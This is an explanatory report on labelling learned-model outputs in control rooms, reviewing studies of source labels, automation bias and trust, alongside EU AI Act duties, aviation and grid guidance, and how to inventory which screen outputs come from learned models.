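# How control room operators should be told which recommendations come from learned models

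## Control rooms, learned models and what a label can say

In a control room, a small crew of operators (called controllers in air traffic) supervises a large technical system, such as a power grid, a chemical plant or a block of airspace, mostly through screens, telephones and remote controls. Some of what their screens show now comes from learned models, which are programs whose outputs depend on patterns that a fitting procedure found in data. Most older control-room software instead follows rules or physical equations that engineers wrote. Operators often see outputs from both on one screen, next to plain measurements, and someone has to decide whether and how to mark the difference.

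### A shift at the desk

A grid operator keeps generation equal to demand from minute to minute and makes sure that no line carries more than it safely can. The operator also holds voltages within bounds and keeps spare generation in reserve (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*). Operators must act immediately on a breach of the most serious kind of limit and respond to a severe frequency deviation within five minutes, but they have thirty minutes for some voltage problems.

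A grid operator's main tool is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which brings in measurements and sends out switching commands. A state estimator calculates load and generation across the network, including places where a meter has failed. Another program, real-time contingency analysis, calculates what would overload if a given line or generator failed next. Much of what the operator reads is therefore calculated rather than measured. The programs mostly have separate displays and alarms, so the operator has to combine the information. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms.

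A console operator in a chemical plant supervises hundreds of automatic controllers, each of which holds a flow, temperature, pressure or level at a target value called a setpoint. The screens show diagrams of the plant with live readings, trend lines and an alarm list. On a quiet shift the operator watches the trends, moves a few setpoints when the feed or the product changes, and talks by radio to colleagues who check pumps and valves on site.

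Air traffic controllers use radar displays and flight details to give pilots instructions that keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Other staff plan further ahead and match the day's traffic to what the weather and the airports allow. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does both jobs. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), weather, airport capacity and other essential data sit in different systems, and controllers often need numerous screens and spreadsheets to access them.

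### Alarms, forecasts and suggestions

A traditional alarm follows a rule, such as sounding when the reactor passes 180 °C. A learned alarm has no such limit, so an operator can't find out which one the plant has crossed. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes one technique called the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to rebuild them. After training on ordinary operation, it rebuilds ordinary readings well and strange ones badly, and the size of the error can trigger the alarm.

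A forecast is an estimate of a future quantity, such as demand at six o'clock. Solar output, for example, can be forecast with or without machine learning. Conventional solar forecasts use numerical weather prediction, which solves equations for how the atmosphere moves. These forecasts arrive only every few hours and often miss fast changes in cloud, according to Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*. Open Climate Fix's own product, Quartz Solar, combines machine learning with live satellite images and weather data.

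A suggestion is a setpoint or action that a system proposes and an operator may accept, change or decline. On a power grid, a program can solve the network equations to find the cheapest generator outputs that keep every line within its limits, even if one line fails, and propose them. In a chemical plant, a learned model might use years of records from a distillation column and propose less steam because the column reached the same purity with less under similar conditions.

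In real systems, it is often harder to tell which parts are learned. SMART, a planning system that the FAA brought into use in September 2026, proposes new routes for flights around weather and congestion. The fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* attributes SMART's forecasts to "AI" but does not identify which steps learn from data. A controller could not tell this from an "AI" label beside a reroute either.

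### Where learned models are in use

In 2021, Cassiadoro and colleagues knew of very little machine learning that had been validated and used on a live grid. Forecasting has changed most since then. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) now uses Quartz Solar in its control room to help decide how much reserve capacity to buy (pv magazine, *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs*, 2025). NESO (2025) found that the new national forecast was 2.8 times better, up to two hours ahead, than the one it used in 2021, and built a web display so that control room staff could consult it. In Texas, ERCOT forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. It averages the results of seven learned models and runs a further neural network to give an additional forecast in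 some kinds of extreme weather.

Alarm tools that use language models are at an earlier stage. *Real Time Operations*, from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, lists a prototype that lets staff query alarm records in ordinary language. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a dashboard from a US national laboratory that runs an AI model on SCADA alarms. Enlit reported that California's grid operator arranged a pilot of a tool for analysing operating procedures and handling equipment outages.

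SMART has had the most public attention of the recent systems that make suggestions. It started in the Washington and Baltimore area and reached Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville in October 2026. Hurt (2026), in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that SMART sends a reroute to the FAA's national command centre, which can forward it to local controllers. They can accept it, and the airline then makes its own choice. More than 200 flights had taken such reroutes by early November, saving about ten minutes on average. The FAA has said that controllers make the final decision in every case, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026).

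Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported that power companies use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven results, or results nobody can audit, limit its wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A utility that cannot do this can hardly give its operators a good account of where an output came from.

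### Why the origin of an output might matter

Tools that don't use learned models can also be wrong. Physics-based grid tools depend on a model of the network, and Cassiadoro and colleagues pointed out that errors in that model can produce false alarms or, worse, no alarm when there is a real problem. ERCOT's market staff have used a rule-based program to find pricing errors, but some errors could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a partly learned replacement because the rules performed poorly.

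The better argument concerns how learned models fail. Suppose engineers fit a model of electricity demand to ten winters in which the temperature never fell below −5 °C, and then a night of −15 °C arrives. The equation for heat loss through a wall holds about as well at the lower temperature, but a pattern fitted to the milder winters may not. If the model is a random forest, one of the techniques in ERCOT's ensemble, it predicts by averaging the outcomes of past cases that resemble the present one, so its forecast can never exceed the highest demand in its training data, however cold the night. The forecast will still appear in the same place on the screen, to the same number of decimals, as on any other evening. ERCOT accordingly lists a large amount of representative data, relevant to the situations in question, among the requirements for a successful model.

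Retraining is the other reason. ERCOT expects to tune its models continually because the grid is changing, sometimes very fast. Engineers who change a rule can usually say what they changed, but retraining adjusts a great many internal numbers at once. A new version can therefore be better on average and worse in some situation that the old one handled well. An operator who has learned over a year that the forecast runs high on foggy mornings may find that it now runs low, even though the screen may look the same.

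Both reasons show only that there is information an operator could use if it came in a suitable form, not that a mark on the screen would help.

### Four things a label can convey

People use "label" for several different pieces of information. In an invented example, power is flowing from a substation called Alder to one called Birch, and the line between them is close to its limit. At 17:10 a program proposes raising the gas unit at Birch from 210 to 250 megawatts by 17:30, so that Birch needs less power from Alder. The table shows four possible labels for this suggestion.

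| Information | Text beside the suggestion | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | "Produced by a learned model." | The kind of program behind the suggestion, and nothing more |
| Reliability statement | "In trials, 90 of 100 suggestions for relieving a line worked." | How often the model is right in general, or in a named kind of situation |
| Confidence display | "Chance that this suggestion will work: 70%." | How likely this particular suggestion is to be right |
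| Out-of-range warning | "Two lines near Birch are out of service. The training data held no case with both out." | That present conditions differ from those of training or testing |

The reliability statement of 90% and the confidence display of 70% can both be correct. If 80 of the hundred trial suggestions each had a 95% chance of working and the other 20 each had a 70% chance, about 76 and 14 would work, or 90 in total. Tonight's suggestion belongs to the 70% group, so an operator who had only the overall figure would trust it too much.

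The out-of-range warning gives operators reason to doubt both numbers. Nobody ran trials with the two lines out together, so the 90 may not apply. The 70% is no more reliable if the same model produced it, because the model estimates its own accuracy from the same data it uses to make suggestions. Such warnings are also hard to produce. A program can easily check whether each input lies within the range of past values, but that check would find nothing unusual here, because each line has been out of service many times and only the combination is new.

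The source label is the least informative and the easiest to add, because it needs no trials or probability estimate. On its own, it gives the operator no reason to accept or decline the Birch suggestion. Its usefulness depends on what the operator already knows about learned models, and this one in particular, and on whether there is time at 17:10 to act on that knowledge.

### What a label could change

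Vigilance is how well an operator keeps watching and checking for failures of the plant or the model. Long stretches of routine work make it harder to sustain. Cassiadoro and colleagues warned that repetitive grid tasks can be boring enough to leave people mentally under-occupied, and so more likely to make mistakes.

Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator trusts a system and how well it performs in the case at hand. A manager at Alaska Airlines told OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that dispatchers were sceptical of an AI routing aid at first, and that it took a while to convince them it was only a decision aid. Their growing trust improved calibration to the extent that the aid's performance on their routes justified it.

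Operators override a system when they decline or change its suggestion, or dismiss its alarm without taking the action it calls for. The override rate is the share of suggestions or alarms that they override, rightly or wrongly. Hurt writes that, according to Delta Air Lines, FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 SMART recommendations, an override rate of about 14%. This figure is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the eight refusals may have been good judgement or missed savings, and some of the 50 acceptances may have been mistakes.

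Appropriate reliance means following an output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Automation bias is one way of falling short. An operator shows it by following a wrong output, or by missing something the system failed to flag, when evidence to the contrary was available. If the Birch suggestion is bad, accepting it is automation bias when a reading on the next screen shows why, but not when no such evidence exists.

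A label could improve one measure of operators' decisions and worsen another. For example, operators might receive 100 suggestions, ten of them wrong and each of those ten contradicted by a reading elsewhere in the room. Without a label, the operators accept everything, so they act correctly 90 times and show automation bias ten times. A source label makes them warier, and they decline 20 suggestions, five bad and 15 good. Automation bias has halved, but correct decisions have fallen from 90 to 80. The override rate has risen from zero to 20%, which a manager might interpret as healthy scepticism or as dislike of the tool. The operators may also have started to check the labelled outputs closely and the unlabelled ones less, which none of these counts would show. Whether the label helped depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If declining a good suggestion wastes a little fuel and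 accepting a bad one overloads a line, the warier operators may well be doing better.

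## Does naming the source change what people do?

To isolate the effect of a source label, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same and change only where people think it came from. Researchers have done this with air traffic controllers, physicians and members of the public. Nearly all of them compared "AI" or "automation" with a human adviser, such as a radiologist or a nurse. A control room designer usually has to choose between a learned model and a program that engineers wrote, or between a label and no label, so even the best of these experiments address a related but different question.

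### Controllers who turned down their own solutions

MUFASA was a European research project on decision aids for air traffic control. In its first study, 16 controllers worked by hand to resolve simulated conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Later, they were given suggested solutions, called advisories, that they believed came from a computer. Some of these were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions. The controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project.

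This could be prejudice against machines. It could also be that controllers don't always solve the same conflict the same way, or that they dislike advice from anyone, including a colleague.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, examined both. They recruited 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, who each solved the same right-angle crossing four times by hand, with other traffic scenarios in between to hide the repetition. Only ten solved it the same way every time, even when meeting any one of four definitions of "the same way" was enough. A controller who rejects their own earlier solution may therefore simply prefer a different one that day.

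Only the five experienced controllers took part in the test of the label. Two weeks after the manual session, they faced the crossing again, now with an aid that drew a suggested solution on the display for them to accept or reject. Before one run, the researchers told them that an air traffic controller had made all the advisories. Before the other, they said that automation had generated them. The dialogue box repeated the source. Half of the advisories followed the controller's own style, and the other half followed a colleague's different but acceptable one. Each controller received four advisories, two under each label, and together they accepted 19 of the 20.

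That result doesn't show whether the label affects acceptance. When people accept nearly everything, a label has no room to raise acceptance (a ceiling effect), and a small sample can easily miss a label that lowers it. If these controllers really tended to refuse 5% of advisories from a human and 20% of those from automation, an experiment with ten advisories under each label would still produce at most one refusal in total about one time in four. Delta Air Lines reported an 86% acceptance rate for SMART, the FAA's rerouting system. Detecting a fall from that rate to 76%, at the usual statistical standards, would take roughly 240 suggestions under each label, and more if the same few operators made all the decisions. Westin and colleagues recognized the problem and ran no significance tests on the label.

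The controllers had some reason to accept the advisories, because the researchers had told them that every one would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Two participants agreed that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. But the simulator did not force anyone to accept advisories, since the nine trainees, who used it without the source labels, accepted only 26 of 36. The trainees rejected four of the 18 (22%) that followed their own style, which is close to the rate in the first study.

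Opinions did differ by label. On a sliding scale, the controllers rated the supposedly human solutions 6.6% safer, 8.6% more efficient and 19% more similar to what they would have done themselves. They rated automation as 10.8% riskier and 10% harder to work with. A separate trust questionnaire showed no such pattern. These answers come from four people, because the researchers lost part of the fifth controller's data, so they only suggest that the label affected how the controllers judged identical advice.

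### Physicians and wrong advice

Studies in medicine have larger samples. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to each of 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians, who often read X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the diagnoses, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

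Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label. That is about half the one-point gap between their ratings of right and wrong advice. The other physicians' ratings did not clearly differ between the labels.

The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Radiologists who were told the advice came from an AI thought less of it, but they followed it as much as their colleagues who were told it came from a human. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of their wrong-advice cases wrong, as did 42% of the other physicians, although the X-ray in front of them contained evidence against the advice. If the AI label had made people more careful, they should have done better on these cases.

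The study doesn't firmly establish that the label has no effect. The regression for radiologists gives an odds ratio of about 1.4 between the two labels, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.9 to 2.2, so a difference large enough to matter in a hospital is still possible. The study also had no group that read the X-rays without advice, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice.

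Gaube and colleagues suspected that the physicians had anchored on the suggested diagnosis and then looked for signs that confirmed it. If so, the harm comes from seeing an answer before forming one's own, and the source of that answer matters little. An operator who reads "raise Birch to 250 megawatts" before looking at the line flows would be in the same position, whatever source is named beside the suggestion.

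*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment by the same group, with 223 physicians. This time all the advice was right, and half of the X-rays had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. Non-radiologists were 5.7% more accurate with the arrows. Radiologists were 3.4% more accurate, but that gain could have been chance.

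This time the AI label also seemed to help. On X-rays without arrows, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high under the AI label as under the human one (odds ratio 2.1, 95% interval 1.2 to 3.6). With arrows, the estimated odds ratio from the same model was only about 1.2, although the difference between the two odds ratios was not significant. The label's effect was also not significant within either group of physicians alone.

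Greater accuracy here means only greater agreement with the advice, so it isn't a reason to favour labels. The advice was always right, and a diagnosis counted as right when the physician agreed with it, so a physician who agreed with everything without looking would have scored 100%. The label also did more than name the source, because it introduced "CHEST-AI" as a well-trained deep-learning model whose record matched that of experts in the field. In the terms used for the Birch example, this combines a source label with a reliability statement, and nobody can tell which of the two the physicians responded to.

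In the 2023 experiment, radiologists no longer rated the AI's advice lower than the human's, and they felt more confident in diagnoses made with the AI, by about a third of a point out of seven. To explain the change, Gaube and colleagues compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, the only condition that both experiments shared. Participants rated the supposed human's advice 5.28 in the first experiment and 5.26 in the second. They rated the AI's 4.96 in the first, where a quarter of all the advice was wrong, and 5.28 in the second, where none was. So a few errors may have lowered ratings of the AI's advice while barely affecting ratings of the human's. The comparison spans two samples recruited two years apart, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised result. But it matters for control rooms, where operators see a model's errors for as long as they work with it.

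### Described expertise

In research on decision aids, pedigree means how expert an adviser appears to be before anyone has seen it work. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) varied an adviser's source (human or machine) and pedigree (novice or expert) in a simulated luggage-screening task. Participants depended more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" human, but when an "expert" machine made mistakes, they relied on it significantly less than on an "expert" human. Westin and colleagues, summarising a later paper by Madhavan and Wiegmann, wrote that people expect more of a machine than of a human if both are novices, and more of the human if both are experts.

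In *Who's the real expert here?*, Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019) had participants choose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs, with advice from a human and an automated system. The researchers varied how they described each adviser. Participants trusted the human more, unless the machine was described as having far greater expertise. Those who trusted an adviser more also relied on it more. The researchers warned designers to be careful about presenting automation as "expert", particularly where it may conflict with a human adviser.

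These studies used laboratory tasks with simple aids, and Madhavan's is more than 20 years old. Still, they suggest that operators rarely treat a source label as neutral. The label "produced by a learned model" doesn't indicate quality, but operators will infer it from the product's name, the vendor's training day or the manager who championed the tool. If a site calls its tool an expert assistant, operators may use it more in the first month but lose trust in it more sharply after the first visible mistake.

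Specialised names don't always help either. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told some people that a piece of health advice came from an "AI nurse" built on medical data, and told others that it came from ChatGPT. The two groups rated the advice about equally.

### Health and money advice for the public

Landrum and colleagues also had a third group, which read the same advice under the name of a registered nurse. The 1,502 US adults in the experiment rated the nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, against 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. The researchers also varied the advice, giving some people advice that fitted common sense and others advice that was accurate but surprising. The common-sense advice scored 3.46 and the surprising advice 3.12, so the content mattered about as much as the source. Content mattered more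 when people judged whether the patient should follow the advice. People were warier of surprising advice about chest pain than about diet, regardless of the named source.

Whatever the label, operators will probably accept a suggestion that matches what they were about to do anyway, and look more closely at one that seems odd, at least when they have time.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read the same answers to patients' questions but were told that the author was a physician, an AI chatbot, or a physician working with AI. In the first experiment, they rated the AI-labelled answers as less reliable by 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the "physician" version would give a higher rating than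 a randomly chosen reader of the AI version about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Ratings of how easy the answers were to understand did not differ.

Answers attributed to a physician working with AI did no better than those attributed to the chatbot alone (d = 0.29 below the physician alone). A designer who plans to soften an "AI" label by adding "reviewed by an engineer" might want to test that wording first.

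Readers in the second experiment were also less willing to follow advice when they believed AI had been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. Each reader could then save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. In the physician group 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% in the chatbot group and 22.9% in the mixed group, and neither difference from the physician group was significant. Saving a link takes almost no effort, though, and is very different from following medical advice.

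Both teams excluded people who could not correctly name the source they had read about. Reis and colleagues excluded 137 of the 1,456 people they recruited for their second experiment, or 9.4%. Excluding them is sensible for measuring how strong a label's effect can be, but it means the published effects describe people who noticed the label, and some operators in a busy control room will not.

Fewer experiments include an unlabelled group, although designers need that group most. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) included one. Readers rated the same AI-written advice higher for overall quality when it was labelled "Expert" than when it had no label (d = 0.47). The clearest effect of labelling therefore came from a false, flattering label. This fits the pedigree experiments better than the idea that people react to the word "AI" itself.

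### From a web page to a shift

Three features of these experiments make their results hard to apply to a control room, and the most serious is the choice of comparison. A radiologist who rates advice lower when it is labeled "AI" is comparing it with a colleague's advice. Grid operators already get most of their calculated information from programs such as the state estimator rather than from colleagues. When a vendor adds a learned forecast, operators will naturally compare it with the old forecast, and the "automation" label in Westin and colleagues' experiment would fit both forecasts.

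People also have social concerns with a human adviser that they don't have with a program. Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, had participants run a simulated industrial process and decide which tasks to hand over to a human or automated partner. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a chemical plant's control room. Trust shaped how people divided the work in both cases, but less strongly with a human partner. With a human partner, the division also depended on how trustworthy participants thought they appeared to that partner. So part of any gap between "human" and "AI" in these experiments may come from the social concerns that a human label adds, and that part would disappear in a comparison between two programs.

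The physicians saw eight cases in one sitting, but an operator may see a learned model's output hundreds of times, and that experience should outweigh a first impression. For example, suppose one operator starts out trusting a labelled tool as if she had already seen it get 7 out of 10 suggestions right, while a colleague starts out trusting an unlabelled one as if he had seen it get 9 out of 10 right. If both tools then get six out of eight right, the operators' estimates of the tools' accuracy are 72% and 83%. After 200 suggestions with 170 right, the estimates are 84% and 85%.

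This only works when operators find out how things turned out, and someone who declines a suggestion often never learns whether it was good. It also works only in ordinary conditions. On a night colder than any in the training data, nobody has a track record to draw on, so the operator has to rely on whatever the label or the product's reputation makes her expect. That is the one situation in which a source label might plausibly be useful, but none of these experiments included such conditions.

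Finally, the experiments contain far more wrong advice than a usable control room tool would. Two of the eight suggestions in the 2021 physician study were wrong. If a tool errs once in 200 suggestions, a sample of eight would rarely include an error, so experimenters have to inflate the error rate. Seeing a mistake every few minutes gives participants good reason to check everything, a reason that operators who see one every few weeks don't have. How a label affects those operators is an open question.

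### Trust

Of the three things a label might change, trust has by far the most evidence. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans when they thought AI was more capable and the task did not call for personal treatment (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). An MIT Sloan summary of the research gives predicting future sales as an example of a task where people prefer AI. Forecasting electricity demand looks similar, so an "AI" label on a load forecast might raise operators' trust slightly.

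An average like that is a poor guide to any one workplace. The supplement to the analysis gives an 80% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting should fall four times out of five. For the favourable kind of task it runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a similar study could well find that people prefer the human. Most of the studies listed in the supplement are about topics such as hiring, restaurants, news and medicine. A handful are about operators, including the experiments by Lewandowsky and colleagues and by Madhavan and Wiegmann. Most of the studies also compared an AI with a human rather than one kind of program with another.

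In a separate analysis of 76,142 consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a smaller average effect, a mild aversion to AI (d = −0.21) that varied with the domain and the label the researchers had used. They argued that consumers' resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. If they are right, results from 2005 or 2015 are weak evidence of how operators now interpret the words "AI" or "learned model".

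Based on this evidence, a source label may shift control room operators' opinion of a tool by a few tenths of a standard deviation, up or down depending on what they already think such tools are good at. The experiments didn't compare those opinions with how well a tool performed in the case at hand, so they don't show whether the shift improves trust calibration.

### Overrides

Opinions were a weak guide to behaviour. Controllers preferred the human source and accepted all but one of the advisories. Radiologists in 2021 rated the AI lower but followed it anyway. In 2023 physicians rated the two sources equally but agreed more with the AI. Gaube and colleagues considered several reasons for the 2021 mismatch: the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, the ratings may not have reflected real attitudes, or the physicians may have answered as they thought they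 should. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to AI in their stated attitudes than in their behaviour. A manager who surveys operators after adding labels will learn what they think of the labels, but should not infer from their answers that they override recommendations more or less than before.

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed record of behaviour. It reports two experiments, each with 46 lay people. Participants checked the same 196 X-rays for broken bones in each of two blocks. Every X-ray came with advice reading "fractured" or "not fractured", and the participant pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was labelled as coming from "AI" in one block and from "other participants" (first experiment) or "radiologists" (second experiment) in the other. The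 advice was wrong more than a third of the time.

People took longer over AI advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for and against the advice until one side reaches a threshold. The model fitted best if people set a higher threshold for AI advice and gathered evidence at the same speed whatever the source. That would mean they were a little more cautious but no better or worse at seeing what was in the picture. The second experiment gave weaker support for this than the first. People's general tendency to agree with any advice was 5 to 30 times as large as the effect of the label.

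The extra caution did not produce better decisions. In the first experiment, the label made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with the advice. In the second, it mattered only when there was no fracture and the advice correctly said so. In those cases, people agreed with radiologists 92% of the time and with the AI 88% of the time. The AI label therefore made people follow some good advice less often, with no matching gain reported in catching bad advice. In the first experiment, a coding error meant that the AI's advice was right on 64% of trials and the human's on 67%, so a little extra caution towards the AI was justified.

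The experiments that measured decisions found small, mixed or no detectable effects on overrides. None of them tested a control room's own operators on a live or realistic system for longer than a session, and the only one with working controllers was too small to detect anything but a very large change. A change of four percentage points in how often people accept good advice could matter if it carried over to control rooms, because it would recur on every shift, though a delay of a tenth of a second would not matter to an operator with five minutes to respond to a frequency deviation.

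### Vigilance

None of these experiments measured vigilance. The closest study is by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), who recorded where 40 people looked while reading health information in a laboratory. The researchers varied the real author (a human professional or a language model) separately from the author named on the label. As in a companion survey of 142 people, readers trusted text more when the label named a human, but they trusted text actually written by a language model more than text written by professionals. Their eye movements, pupil size, heart rate variability and skin temperature also differed with the label.

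These results show that readers processed the text differently under different labels. But a person can look longer at a paragraph because it is interesting, confusing or suspicious, and the researchers did not examine whether looking longer helped anyone catch a mistake. The slower responses that van Maanen and colleagues recorded have the same limitation.

A half-hour web study can't provide the conditions for a real test. Operators would need to use a mostly reliable tool long enough to get used to it, while other tasks competed for their attention, and then encounter a failure without warning. The experimenter would record whether they noticed and how long it took. Some failures should be in unlabelled outputs, in case operators have begun to neglect those.

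A source label cannot directly help when a model misses a problem. If a learned alarm stays silent while a compressor overheats, there is no output to label, and the operator has to notice the temperature trend unaided.

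## Deciding which outputs to mark, and in what words

A source label alone seems to change operators' decisions very little, so a designer could reasonably leave it off. Before deciding, the designer needs to check whether any law requires a label and identify which outputs on the site's screens would carry one, which is usually the harder task.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed obligations, and the strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider and the utility that uses it is the deployer.

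The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that deployers can understand the outputs and use them properly, and to supply clear instructions. Those instructions must cover what the system can do and the limits of its performance, according to *Recital 72*, part of the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Springlex's copy of *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* requires the utility, as deployer, to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Under *Article 14*, as summarised by the European Commission, the design must also let people oversee the system while it runs and, among other things, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias.

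The Act requires that the utility receive a written account of what the system does badly. None of these articles requires the utility to put a source label beside a forecast on an operator's screen. But an operator can hardly oversee a system without knowing which numbers come from it, and a utility that hid this would have trouble showing that its operators could do the job Article 14 describes.

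Article 50 comes closer to requiring a source label. Since August 2026, it has required that people who interact directly with an AI system be told that it is AI, unless that is obvious. This would cover a chat assistant that answers questions about alarm records, but probably not a line on a demand chart.

The high-risk duties were due to start for energy supply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as energy supply, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

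Older tools may stay outside the rules for much longer, because the duties apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before the deadline, later copies of the same type and model are treated the same way. The recital that explains this doesn't mention retraining, so a utility that refits its forecasting model every month can't tell from it whether refitting counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

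The same regulation redefined "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A recital adds that systems meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or performance optimisation don't meet the purpose test. A vendor could therefore try to avoid that test by describing a demand forecast as optimisation. The failure test is harder to avoid, because a forecast that is far too low on a freezing evening can leave the grid short of reserve and risk a blackout that endangers people. Regulators and courts will have to settle how direct the danger must be. A tool that proposes output changes to keep a line within its limits, like the one in the Birch example, probably meets both tests.

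Chemical plants are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, so the Act would normally cover a plant's learned tools only as safety components of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment. The 2026 regulation removed machinery from most of the Act's direct scope and directed the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Aviation is also handled separately, and the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

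The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes, in a concept paper on machine learning whose second issue appeared in 2024, that a tool indicate how reliable its output is. The tool could display a measure of uncertainty or warn when conditions are outside the range it was designed for. Either would be more useful to a controller than a source label. The concept paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA put draft specifications for trustworthy AI out for consultation.

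In the United States, the closest thing to a rule on telling users about learned models comes from medicine. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users access to a long list of "source attributes" in plain language, including the tool's purpose, its training data, its test performance and the uses its developer warns against. In effect, this information must be one click away from the output. The rule applies to models that derived relationships from training data, which is almost exactly the line between learned models and other programs. The health department proposed removing the requirement in December 2025, so a control room would do better to borrow the list without citing the rule as its authority.

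Grid and plant owners also have voluntary guidance from security agencies. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with seven partner agencies for people who run physical equipment by computer. They advise owners to list every AI component and everything that relies on one, to log inputs and outputs, and to learn in which states a system gives unreliable results. Contracts should require vendors to explain where they have embedded AI, and vendors should report signs that it can give improper advice. The agencies would also like the displays that operators already use to include charts of the AI system's performance, but these charts would not label each output.

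The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada. One of them, TOP-010, requires transmission operators to have a way of showing control room staff the quality of the data and analysis behind their regular reliability checks. The requirement applies equally to learned models and physical equations, so it doesn't give staff a way to tell which results come from learned models either. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations is advisory. Its most useful finding here concerns the people who would have to do the labelling.

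### Drawing up the inventory

When NERC interviewed people in the industry for that white paper, it found that some organisations were using AI systems without recognising them as AI, and that some products sold as AI were not. Utilities have forecast demand with neural networks since the 1990s, and someone who has worked with one for 20 years thinks of it simply as the load forecast. Vendors also have reason to label rule-based products "AI". A manager who emails staff to ask which tools use AI can therefore expect both errors in the replies.

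Starting from what operators do works better. Someone sits through several shifts, including a busy one, and writes down each action that followed from something on a screen, such as raising a generator, buying reserve, refusing an outage request or sending a crew to look at a transformer, along with the output that prompted it. This list will be shorter than the list of installed software, but it will include things no software list contains, such as a spreadsheet that a forecaster emails at six every morning.

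The next step is to trace each output back through its inputs until every branch ends in a measurement, a typed value or an equation that engineers wrote. Vendors will have to help. It is better to ask them "Does any part of this calculation use values that software fitted to past data, which data, and when did you last refit it?" than "Is it AI?", because their engineers can answer the first question without deciding what AI is.

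Taken literally, even that question covers too many tools. A state estimator produces numbers by fitting, but it fits current voltages to current meter readings through the network's equations and uses nothing learned from past data. The contingency analysis that uses its results doesn't rely on learning from past data either. According to PNNL, a US national laboratory, NERC's standards require grid operators to run that analysis at least every 30 minutes. Neither the estimator's outputs nor the analysis's should carry a source label.

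A regression forecast belongs on the list of learned outputs, because a straight line fitted to ten mild winters can go wrong on an extremely cold night for the same reason as a neural network. CISA and its partners treat traditional statistical modelling as separate from machine learning and focus their guidance on machine learning, which makes sense for computer security but not for deciding which outputs to mark for operators.

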